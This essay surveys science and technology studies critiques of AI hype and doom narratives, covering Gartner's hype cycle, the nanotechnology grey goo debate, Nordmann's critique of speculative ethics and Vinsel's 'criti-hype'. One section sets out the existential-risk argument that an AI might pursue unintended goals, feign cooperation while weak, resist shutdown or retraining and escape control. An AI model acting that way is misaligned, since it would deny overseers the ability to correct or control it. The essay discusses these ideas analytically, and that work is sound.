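# What science and technology studies says against AI hype and AI doom

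## What science and technology studies is, and what it argues against

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic field that studies how people and institutions make science and technology, and how science and technology affect society in turn. Some STS scholars, along with writers from neighbouring fields, criticise how companies, governments and researchers talk about artificial intelligence. They object both to hype, meaning exaggerated promises that attract attention and money and influence policy, and to what they call doom narratives, in which advanced AI destroys or disempowers humanity. They think both rest on the same mistaken picture of technology. People who take existential risk seriously (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) reply that their warning rests on particular arguments about particular machines, and that a theory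 of how societies talk about the future cannot refute those arguments.

STS stands for either "science and technology studies" or "science, technology and society". Sheila Jasanoff, a pioneer of the field who teaches it at Harvard, accepts both names, and in Social Science Bites' *Sheila Jasanoff on Science and Technology Studies* (2022) she described them as two phases of one field. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, in *What is STS?*, traces the field's roots to the years between the world wars and the start of the Cold War, when historians, sociologists and some scientists took an interest in how knowledge, technology and society affect one another. The best-known result was Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which helped scholars to treat scientific facts as the products of socially conditioned investigation. A fact produced in this way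 can still be true. Similarly, explaining who made a forecast about AI, and why, does not settle whether it will come true.

### Three tools

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. STS scholars have argued against it for decades. In *Addressing technological change*, Wajcman (2002) found that this view was still dominant in social theory. She contrasted it with the STS position that technology and society shape each other, so the conditions in which people build and use a device also shape the device.

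STS scholars argue that an invention does not transform society by itself. Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026) describes the Segway, the two-wheeled electric scooter that Dean Kamen developed around 2001. The machine worked, using sensors and motors to keep a standing rider upright at up to 12 miles an hour. But it was expensive and heavy, it could not manage stairs, and many people found it frightening to ride, so it ended up being used for city tours and police patrols in airport terminals. Few STS scholars would deny that some technologies do transform societies, as railways, aircraft, the internet and the shipping container did, and the Prospect article grants determinism some merit for that reason.

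While the Segway was still a secret project, Steve Jobs called it as big a deal as the personal computer, and John Doerr's venture capital firm, Kleiner Perkins, put in $38 million, at the time its largest investment in any company. The sociology of expectations studies events like this, in which statements about the future steer money, research and policy in the present. Its standard reference is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), an editorial by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente. Brown and Michael had already explained in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that promises matter most at the beginning, because nobody can demonstrate a product's usefulness before it reaches the market, yet somebody has to keep paying for it.

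Van Lente had described the mechanism in the 1990s. A researcher wins support with a broad promise. The funders then turn the promise into requirements, and the researcher has to meet them, revise them or explain the shortfall. Scholars in this tradition call such promises performative, meaning that they help bring about what they describe. The Segway also shows the limit of this effect, since its promise persuaded investors but not commuters.

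A forecast that AI may end humanity can attract grants and the attention of journalists and legislators, much as a forecast of abundance does. A correct forecast would attract the same money and attention, so attracting them doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. The sociology of expectations can trace how a prediction affects budgets and careers, but judging whether the prediction is right requires other evidence.

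The third tool works on a larger scale. Jasanoff and the sociologist Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can deliver. Their original case was nuclear power. They argued in 2009 that the state in the United States presented itself as the responsible regulator of a dangerous force that needed containing, while in South Korea the same technology stood for national development.

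Governments have treated AI in a similar way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and concluded that it called for national leadership. But each wrote its own culture, politics and economics into the story, and so they set out on different paths of development. Bareis and Katzenbach add that such stories tend to lock countries in, because investments have to earn returns and promises have to be kept.

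### Hype and the "hype cycle"

In everyday speech, hype means exaggeration, but STS scholars usually use the word for a social process with many participants. Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London, calls technological hype "an act of persuasion". Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became famous, builds on that idea. Bareis defines hype as a social dynamic in which people exaggerate the value of a future for their own advantage, and stage and circulate that future with a strong appeal to emotion. Bareis calls the instigators "hypers" and stresses that they need journalists, investors and ordinary users to pass the claim along. Bareis compares hypers to the bullshitter described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who, unlike a liar, does not care whether the statement is true. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, defines hype more loosely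 to include promotion, exaggerated claims, collective frenzy, leadership and strong emotion, along with their influence on economies, politics and the media.

Scholars disagree about how much hype is deliberate. *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis, 2025) calls hype a deliberate project that steers the public imagination towards futures that often benefit elites. Michelle Venetucci, an ethnographer at Yale who did fieldwork in Silicon Valley between 2022 and 2024, found less deliberate planning. In an abstract for the conference panel *Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos and Belsunces, 2025), Venetucci describes start-up founders who often changed their grand claims as they looked for a market that investors would back. In this account, the founders held their beliefs weakly, and the pressures of venture capital explained their behaviour better than ideology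 did. If Venetucci is right, exposing the motives of a few famous executives will leave most hype unexplained.

The definition is also difficult to apply, because someone must first judge whether the promised value is plausible. In the published article, Bareis describes that value as exaggerated and "implausible", a word that does not appear in the definition in the preprint, *Ask Me Anything!*. Yet Bareis also argues that criticism on grounds of evidence or implausibility fails to capture what hype is. We can judge the claims about the Segway in hindsight, but the two sides still dispute whether the claims about advanced AI are plausible, and calling those claims hype does not settle the dispute.

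The most familiar theory of hype came from a consultancy. In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, drew a curve of expectations over time. Gartner divides it into five phases:

1. An "innovation trigger": a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists.
2. A "peak of inflated expectations": some early successes, and many failures.
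3. A "trough of disillusionment": experiments disappoint, interest wanes and some producers fail.
4. A "slope of enlightenment": firms learn where the technology helps, and better versions appear.
5. A "plateau of productivity": mainstream adoption takes off.

Fenn first meant the curve as a warning to buyers. According to the book chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, which draws on interviews with Fenn, it later became a tool for timing investments, which a bold firm might use to buy in the trough, before its competitors did.

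STS scholars classify the hype cycle as a folk theory. The term comes from Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology. In Rip (2006), *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, a folk theory is a generalisation that practitioners draw from their own experience to guide future action. One of Rip's examples is the belief, common among nanotechnologists and policy makers, that genetically modified food had reached an impasse with the public and that nanotechnology would do the same unless they changed their approach. Such beliefs may have some basis in experience, but nobody has checked them systematically. Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a blog post that summarises the paper, reports that Rip also classed the hype cycle as a folk theory, a plausible storyline that people present as an empirical finding. The programme of a 2003 workshop in Utrecht, preserved in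 Expectations Network's *Expectations in Science & Technology* (2003), already included a session on whether cycles of hype and disappointment are a general phenomenon.

A column in The Economist estimated how often technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle, extending earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany. It used Gartner's placements of technologies on the curve along with additional data. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went through the whole sequence from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide adoption. Many spread without these swings in enthusiasm. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never came out. These estimates depend on the judgement of Gartner's analysts about where each technology stood, but any bias from that source would probably favour the curve.

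The hype cycle is a form of determinism because it leaves out failures, so every technology on the chart seems to be on its way to the plateau. Prospect observes that companies like this reading because it makes a failed product look like one that has not reached its plateau yet. Sceptics could make the opposite mistake with Gartner's 2024 chart, which placed generative AI at the entrance to the trough, by taking it as a forecast that the excitement was about to collapse. The cycle supports neither conclusion if it is not a law.

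Academic interest in hype grew in 2024. At a joint conference of the European and international STS associations, Vassilis Galanos and Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves organised a double panel to define what they called critical hype studies. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Bareis recalled the group's founders being surprised at how little academic literature on hype they found. Michalec, another member, is more modest about the novelty and points out that the sociology of expectations had been active for over 20 years. The newer group chiefly adds an interest in power. Belsunces told Hendrix that people differ greatly in their capacity to create hype, their access to platforms and their influence over investors and regulators.

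The group grew quickly. Its first conference, in Barcelona in September 2025, had more than 400 registered participants and 80 presentations, according to *First Hype Studies Conference* (2025), a notice from Bareis's research institute, Human-IST. A 57-page position paper with 21 authors, *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, followed in February 2026. In it, Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) argue that hype shapes which futures people consider possible and fundable, and often narrows the alternatives. The members know they may seem to be hyping their own field, and Michalec jokes about the risk of becoming a hype woman for hype studies.

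### The argument for existential risk

The argument these critics dispute is older than ChatGPT and does not depend on any company's marketing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early book-length version in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gave a recent and much more confident version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has four steps.

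First, AI may come to exceed human ability at nearly everything that matters for power, including science, strategy and persuasion. Human intelligence evolved under tight biological limits, and there is no reason to think it is the highest level possible. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, setting off what he called an "intelligence explosion". That would make the change faster, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

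Second, the goals of such a system may not match human ones. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system can be extremely good at reaching ends that no human would choose. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers train modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing in its goals line by line. Many different inner aims could produce the same good behaviour during training, so the system could pursue something its developers did not want once it has new options.

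The third step is that the system may resist correction. A system can achieve nearly any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and has more resources. A capable system that foresees being shut down or retrained therefore has a reason to prevent it, and while the system is still weak, the best way to do so may be to appear cooperative. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. Humans might be in the way, or might be living on resources the system could use.

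Finally, the loss would be permanent. Engineers made aircraft and boilers safe largely by studying accidents. If a system more capable than humanity took control, nobody could study the accident and try again.

Each step depends on those before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the probability of the first step multiplied by that of each later step given the earlier ones. Four steps at 80% each give about 41%. At 50% each, they give about 6%, which most proponents would still call an intolerable chance of extinction. Yudkowsky has long objected to this method because, he argues, people who split a claim into many steps tend to set each probability too low and overlook other routes to the same outcome. Either way, to refute the argument, a critic has to say which step fails or why a small probability should not govern policy.

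Many STS critics instead question how the debate is framed. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one text each from three groups: MIRI for existential risk, the investor Marc Andreessen for those who want to speed AI up, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's harms to marginalised people. They conclude that each group treats the course of technology as settled in advance and so narrows the choice of policies. They also fault the critics of AI, saying that some see its present harms as so deeply rooted that reform is futile. Three texts are weak evidence about three movements, and the charge of determinism fits MIRI only in part. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, MIRI wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development, with an "off switch", which makes sense only if people can still choose. MIRI does sound deterministic about what a misaligned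 superintelligence would do once somebody had built it. But it has reasons for that view, in the second and third steps, and calling the view an imaginary does not answer them.

### What the critics hold in common, and who they are

The critics agree that AI matters, that its effects depend on institutions, and that neither salvation nor extinction is built into it. Laws, employers, investors, professional standards, infrastructure and ordinary people's willingness to use a product all help shape what a technology becomes. In the critics' view, a forecast that predicts humanity's fate from a machine's abilities alone leaves out most of what determines the outcome. They accept that AI can do serious harm, and most think it is already doing some. They attribute harm to arrangements that people can change, and they argue that talk of an unavoidable future, good or bad, helps discourage people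 from trying.

Only some of the people who argue this way work in STS. Lee Vinsel, Stilgoe, Bareis and Belsunces work in or close to the field. Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that adopts a company's inflated claims. Belsunces is a sociologist of design and technology at the Open University of Catalonia. Alfred Nordmann is a philosopher of technology who began objecting to speculative ethics during the debate over nanotechnology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists associated with Princeton. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" makes compatible arguments about how slowly inventions spread, and they are more willing than most of the others to say which technical and economic steps in the standard argument they doubt.

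Three prominent critics come from still other fields. Emily Bender is a linguist, Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded DAIR, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who once worked within the existential-risk movement and now attacks it. Their main concerns are the harms AI does now, the labour behind it, and the ideology they see in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can.

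## The nanotechnology debate and the case against reasoning from remote possibilities

Nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, set off a debate in the 2000s much like today's debate about AI. Enthusiasts promised abundance, a few well-informed people warned of extinction, and some scholars replied that both groups were treating a machine nobody had built as if it were already on its way.

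### Grey goo and Bill Joy's warning

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularized the term "nanotechnology" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would build products with atomic precision, making almost anything cheap and almost any disease curable. An assembler might also build a copy of itself. The science writer Philip Ball explains that Drexler's machines consisted mostly of diamond, which is pure carbon, so they could get their carbon from sugar, wood or people. A single machine would do little harm, but after 50 doublings there would be about a quadrillion. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnology enthusiasts called this the grey goo problem.

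Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in the Wired magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a new danger because their products could replicate themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

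Joy had once doubted that nanotechnology would work. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he came to think that a breakthrough leading to assemblers was likely within 20 years. He also expected that computers would be a million times as powerful in 2030 as in 2000, enough for intelligent robots that could copy themselves. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield, a kind of immune system for the planet, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere. Joy instead proposed "relinquishment", an agreement by humanity not to develop the most dangerous technologies. The United States had set a precedent by giving up biological weapons unilaterally. Joy thought that people had to act early because it might later be impossible to correct course.

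John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied the same month in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision, by which they meant looking at a technology alone and leaving out the people around it. They also complained that futurologists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", assuming that once somebody has taken the first step, the rest are trivial. Joy had reasoned from molecular circuits to assemblers, and from assemblers to an accident that destroys the biosphere, and each of these steps is very large.

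*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version, gave historical examples. As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. Protest, regulation, cost and technical problems held back construction, and only about 100 were running by then. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but boycotts and lawsuits changed the industry's prospects within a few years. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize turned up in the food supply.

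Brown and Duguid also argued that a replicator needs a suitable environment, and that the artificial replicators researchers were designing would have worked only under carefully controlled conditions. Society could therefore limit replication by controlling the environment, as it does with hygiene and quarantine. Brown and Duguid added that exaggerated fears themselves do harm. Thomas Malthus calculated that population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only nine-fold, and his reasoning helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. Population actually grew about six-fold, and food production kept up.

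I find the nuclear example less reassuring than they did. Social forces slowed the building of power stations, but they did not stop the arms race. Joy recounts that a plan for international control failed in 1946 and that both superpowers had hydrogen bombs by 1955. Consumers can boycott maize, and neighbours can object to a reactor, but neither group has much influence over a secret military programme or a sudden laboratory accident.

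Brown and Duguid called figures like Joy "self-unfulfilling prophets", whose warnings lead society to prevent what they predict, and did not tell people to ignore him. If they are right, a warning was not necessarily foolish just because the disaster never happened.

Brown and Duguid's judgement of AI has aged badly. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or learning abilities of a five-year-old, and that artificial life would remain mainly a metaphor until it could do things like enter a debate or design a lab. AI systems now debate fluently and help to run experiments. This mistake does not undermine their general advice to look at society, but they had used the supposed limits of the machines to support their confidence that the danger was remote.

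Drexler, the most important advocate of the grey goo scenario, stopped advocating it in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. They argued that a desktop factory with tiny working parts would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", though he maintained that physical law did not forbid it, and wished he had picked a less catchy name. The chief danger, he wrote, was how people would choose to use powerful technologies under economic and strategic competition. In a later comment, he described the grey goo stories as popular fantasies based on ideas that were already obsolete a few years after his book.

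Drexler had an interest in calming people, since the fear was hurting the field he had founded. But his argument about incentives does not depend on his motives. The case for grey goo was weakened by arguments of this kind, about designs and why anyone would build them. Drexler did not regret raising the risk, and still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the dangers.

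### Nordmann's "if and then"

Joy's critics had disputed a forecast, but Alfred Nordmann, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected to the form of reasoning. His *If and Then* (2007) is mainly about human enhancement, the hope that nanotechnology and related fields would give people new senses, direct links between brain and machine, or even immortality. Nordmann criticised both those who welcomed this future and those who deplored it for taking its arrival for granted, and he called their work speculative ethics.

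The faulty argument begins with the claim that if a certain technology became possible, a certain moral problem would follow. The speaker then drops the "if" and treats the problem as one that demands attention now, as though a merely possible future were inevitable. Nordmann calls this the "radical foreshortening of the conditional".

His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could abolish ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The foreshortened version is that anyone who questions immortality research today is complicit in murder. But nobody has shown that the research can succeed, and "if A, then B" gives no reason to accept B without a reason to accept A.

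Nordmann describes several ways writers drop the "if". One is to extend a trend. Minutes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces noted that paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 (about five letters) a few years later. The minutes projected that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling out words through concentration was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend.

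Another move is to reverse the burden of proof. Nordmann quotes a 2006 essay in which Nick Bostrom argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann took this as an inference from "we cannot be sure it is impossible" to "it is as likely as not", and compared it to creationists demanding equal standing with evolutionary biology. This seems to me unfair to Bostrom, who concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration, and whose caution looks better in 2026 than Nordmann's objection does.

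The case against reasoning from remote possibilities relies on a distinction between what is physically possible, meaning that it breaks no law of nature, and what is technically possible, meaning that people can build it. Assemblers may have been physically possible. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann complained that it is too much to expect a citizen to prepare for everything that does not contradict a few laws of nature.

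Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource, which people should not waste on incredible futures while present developments go unexamined. His main example was deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression when switched on. It already worked, and it raised disturbing questions about remote control of a person's mood. He thought talk of thought-reading machines was drawing attention away from less spectacular technologies like this one, including new materials and rooms full of networked sensors. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* later made a similar complaint about the ethics of brain science, but allowed that extreme examples may have a place in basic moral philosophy.

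Nordmann also argued that enhancement debates are unintelligible, because people cannot really imagine themselves as something other than what they are. Even if he is right about enhancement, his argument does not apply to extinction, because people can understand what it would mean for everyone to die without imagining a new kind of human being.

He saw value in some kinds of thinking about the future. He accepted action on global warming because the public had first satisfied itself that the trend was real, and the forecast did not depend on a scientific breakthrough. He welcomed science fiction and thought experiments as ways for people to learn what they value. He also recommended asking why anyone should now accept a promise of a technological future, which directs attention to the people making the promise and the research they want funded.

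### The reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in the same journal in 2008. She argued that a ban on overly speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought the concern about speculation was a distraction, and that ethicists should focus on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, even if that is not the most current problem or the one most likely to arise.

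Roache used the scarcity of attention as an argument against Nordmann. If there is too little attention for everything, somebody has to decide how to divide it, and "current problems first" is a value judgement like any other. It gives great weight to how likely and how near a harm is, and rather little to how large it would be. Roache pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it is bad enough, so considering only "credible" threats may miss some that matter. Judgements of credibility aren't neutral either, since they vary with how desirable, familiar or controllable people find the prospect.

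Timing, which Joy had raised, also matters. Nordmann described with some approval waiting until a real problem appears, as ethicists did with nanotechnology until evidence emerged that some nanoparticles might be toxic. This works when the first harm is small enough to learn from. When the first harm might be too large for that, people have to decide years earlier what to build and who should control it, because by the time they were certain of the harm, it would be too late to act.

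Defenders of foresight don't have to drop the "if". A family can buy fire insurance without believing that its house will burn down. It considers how likely a fire is and how bad one would be, and pays a premium in proportion. Nordmann is right that some writers skip the question of likelihood. But his criticism applies to those who treat a possibility as a fact, and much less to those who say how likely they think it is and act accordingly.

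*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which draws on the history of environmental ethics, adds that speculation can reveal values and questions that would otherwise go unnoticed. I think this is true, but it is a weaker claim than Roache's, because a seminar on immortality, for example, might produce good questions and still be a poor use of a regulator's time.

### Two calculations

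The two sides often argue with different sums. The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. Suppose somebody predicts that AI will kill everyone, and that the prediction depends on five steps:

1. A company builds a system far more capable than people.
2. The system has aims that its developers did not intend.
3. The developers fail to notice in time.
4. The system escapes their control.
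5. It then kills everyone.

A critic gives each of the prediction's five steps a 70% chance. The chance that all five happen is then about 17% (0.7⁵), so the whole story is probably false even though each step is more likely than not. The critic concludes that the prediction persuades people through good storytelling, since listeners who accept each step tend to accept the ending.

A defender replies that even a 1% chance would be enough to deserve urgent attention. The expected loss is the number of deaths multiplied by the probability that they occur, and 1% of about eight billion people is 80 million. The defender argues that few present harms are that large. By the same method, the critic's own 17% gives an expected loss of more than 1.3 billion, so the critic's calculation hardly refutes the defender.

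The critic's calculation leaves out dependence between the steps. If developers have already built a system with the wrong aims and failed to notice, its escape may be much more likely than it first seemed. If the first step has a probability of 70% and each of the others 90%, the combined probability is 46%. Dependence can also lower the combined probability, which falls to about 2% if the later steps are 40% each.

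Yudkowsky's point about overlooked routes also applies here, since the disaster might come through deliberate misuse or through a slow transfer of power that nobody planned. If a second, independent route also had a 17% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 31%. The inputs are also guesses, and their errors multiply. Changing every 70% to 60% lowers the 17% to 8%, and changing every 70% to 80% raises it to 33%.

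The defender's 1% is a guess too, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If the probability is one in a million, the expected loss falls to 8,000 deaths, and at one in a billion it falls to eight. There is no record of past extinctions by AI to help us choose between these figures. An argument of this form can also justify almost any demand if the stakes are large enough, and a person can always imagine a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

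Even with a correct expected loss, policymakers need to know how far a particular measure would reduce the risk, and at what cost. A programme that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, but other measures might achieve nothing, or even do harm, as the reaction to Malthus did. The defender also has to show that the proposed action works, which is a separate and often harder argument.

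The two sides talk past each other because the critics are calculating whether to believe a forecast, and the defenders whether to prepare for it. A person can reasonably disbelieve a forecast and still take precautions. Their deeper disagreement is about whether anyone can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented event. Nordmann thinks that such a future is unknowable, and that using it in calculations makes it seem more real than it is. His opponents answer that a government that won't estimate the probability still has to decide how much to spend, and that spending nothing treats the risk as negligible.

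### From assemblers to AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's phrase to scenarios of existential risk from AI. But the comparison with nanotechnology has weakened in one important respect, because capable AI exists. Nobody ever built a molecular assembler, and Joy's 20 years ended in 2020, whereas researchers can test whether a given AI system deceives its users or resists correction. Nordmann's complaint that there was no present trend to extend does not fit AI, because people measure its performance every month.

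Nordmann's own criteria also admit more extrapolations now than they did in 2007. He allowed that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underwrites currently funded research. Several of the world's best-funded companies say they are trying to build AGI. Nordmann would still want to question that vision before working out its consequences, but he could hardly call it a distraction from present research when it is the stated purpose of that research.

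In the essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar addresses a related worry, that anyone who plans for powerful AI has to agree at least partly with the people who profit from its promise. Lazar defends looking ahead within a "technological horizon", which is roughly the set of possible worlds that we can reliably envision by projecting forward from present capabilities and institutions. An AI agent that manages a person's finances falls within that horizon. It is much less clear whether a superintelligence does, and the existence of today's systems does not settle the question. Those systems satisfy part of the first "if" in the argument for existential risk, but the later steps, about aims and loss of control, still need their own evidence.

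Brown and Duguid's point about environments applies partly to AI. An AI system needs chips, electricity and people to maintain both, which gives governments something to control. But software copies itself far more easily than a diamond machine would, and the computers it needs are already all over the world. Drexler's answer to the grey goo problem does not apply to AI. He could argue that nobody had a reason to build a runaway replicator, but companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI that is more capable and needs less supervision.

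## Vinsel's "criti-hype" and critics who repeat what companies claim

Nordmann complained that ethicists took the arrival of human enhancement for granted. Lee Vinsel, a historian at Virginia Tech, made a related complaint that many critics of the technology industry get their picture of a product from the company selling it. He called this habit "criti-hype" in "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype", an essay published on Medium in February 2021.

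Criti-hype is criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. For example, a company claims that its product will change everything, and the critic accepts the claim but argues that the change will be terrible. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay in a journal from a German design school, calls such writing parasitic because the critic needs the hype as material and often inflates it. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow defines criti-hype more narrowly in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, a 2022 blog post, as criticism that repeats its target's self-serving myths.

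Vinsel does not object to criticism itself. Petit Fours' *On curiosity, critical affects, and AIxHealth* (2025) quotes a later essay in which he grants that the harms of social media "seem real enough" and asks that criticism start from "a realistic picture of the way the world is".

### Zuboff and *The Social Dilemma*

Vinsel's main academic example was Shoshana Zuboff's bestseller *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff defines surveillance capitalism as a system that treats people's experience as "free raw material" and turns it into data about their behaviour (quoted in Current Affairs' *Putting the 'Capitalism' in 'Surveillance Capitalism'*, 2021). Companies such as Google record what people search for, read and buy, use machine learning to predict what they will do next, and sell the predictions to advertisers. Zuboff argues that the companies have also learned to change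 what people do, and that this threatens free will.

Critics disagree about whether the data gives the companies control over behaviour, though few people dispute that they collect it. Before Vinsel coined "criti-hype", Doctorow, writing for Boing Boing (2020), agreed that the companies have too much influence but rejected the idea that they had built "a mind-control ray to sell us fidget spinners". Hafermalz (2021), in a review of the book, found its arguments prescient but warned that a deterministic account of people's relationship with technology may inadvertently support the story that algorithms are all-powerful.

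The other main example was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the hold social media companies have over their users. As Loeb describes it in *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, Tristan Harris recounts a personal awakening while working at Google, and Zuboff explains surveillance capitalism. The film then shows companies pursuing engagement, growth and advertising revenue. Former insiders like Harris know how the products work, but they may overrate how well the products persuade people, because they spent years building them and have reason to believe they succeeded.

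Törnberg (2025), in *Hype, financial narratives, and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism*, reports that the film reached 38 million viewers, and finds it instructive that a platform, Netflix, was willing to distribute an apparent indictment of the platforms' business model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Netflix sold subscriptions and carried no advertising in 2020.

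### How a critic can help a sales pitch

The argument has four steps:

1. A firm overstates its power. By Doctorow's account, Google and Facebook tell advertisers that machine learning and popular psychology can get past a person's judgement and steer what the person buys.
2. A critic accepts the overstatement and condemns the firm for having such power.
3. The critic's alarm makes the claim more believable, since nobody expects an opponent to flatter the firm.
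4. Researchers and legislators respond to the claim instead of to effects that somebody has measured.

The third step is plausible, but it has the least evidence behind it. Doctorow's example is a speech at Stanford in April 2022, in which Barack Obama blamed algorithms for spreading conspiracy theories. Doctorow imagined Google adding "even Obama says so!" to its sales literature. Neither he nor Törnberg shows that any advertiser or investor paid more because of something a critic said, and alarm can also drive away customers and bring on regulation.

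The fourth step matters because different diagnoses lead to different laws. As Doctorow summarises her, Zuboff thought that machine learning had given the companies a permanent advantage, which breaking them up would not remove. Doctorow thinks their power comes from monopoly, in which case breaking them up is the obvious remedy. He also thinks surveillance helps advertisers find people but does little to persuade them. A company that sells cheerleading uniforms can advertise to cheerleaders, and a seller of quack remedies can reach people who already distrust vaccines. Neither needs to control anybody's mind, though this targeting is a real change in advertising and, in the second case, a harmful one.

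Törnberg adds that an overstated claim can still give a firm real power. Investors believed that Uber would benefit from network effects, becoming more valuable with every driver and rider who joined until no competitor could catch up. Their money paid for part of the fare, which made a five-dollar ride look like proof that the technology was efficient. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash later spent $200 million to win a California ballot measure that let them avoid giving drivers employee-like protections. Törnberg argues that a regular taxi company with the same funding could probably have done much of this.

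So critics were right to call Uber powerful, but probably wrong if they credited that power to its data. Uber has since become profitable, which makes it even harder to judge how far the original claims were false.

### Wishful worries

In his essay, Vinsel drew on the historian of technology David Brock, who in 2019 had described "wishful worries", or "problems that it would be nice to have". The science writer John Horgan repeats some of Brock's examples in Scientific American's *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement*, including how people will fight boredom once biotechnology has greatly lengthened their lives and how they can protect their privacy when technology allows telepathy. Brock contrasted these worries with "actual agonies" such as ecological collapse, growing inequality and the rise of fascistic movements.

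Horgan gives an example involving a commercial product, the antidepressant Prozac. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer suggested that the drug could make healthy people "better than well", and worried that people who were always happy might not be fully human. Horgan guesses that many readers skipped the philosophy and wanted the drug, which became one of the best-selling medicines of all time. But according to Horgan, Prozac was no more effective than older antidepressants, so Kramer was worrying about an effect the drug did not have.

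Horgan agrees with Joy that waiting for certainty can mean acting too late. He asks only that people start from a realistic view of current research.

The phrase "wishful worries" describes problems that would be nice to have, such as living long enough to get bored, so it does not fit extinction very well. Much of the later use of "criti-hype" comes from the suspicion that a company might still welcome the idea that its machine could kill everyone. For example, Vice devoted a podcast episode to Vinsel's essay and the fear that AGI will fire nuclear weapons or turn people into paperclips.

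### Generative AI and the choice of research topics

In 2023, Vinsel wrote about generative AI for business leaders in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Its subtitle describes technology bubbles as "bad information environments". Vinsel argued that bubbles depend on stories about how a technology will develop, and that the early stories are almost always wrong. The people best placed to tell them, such as vendors, consultants and industry analysts, often profit from the excitement, and journalists afraid of missing out report more than the facts support.

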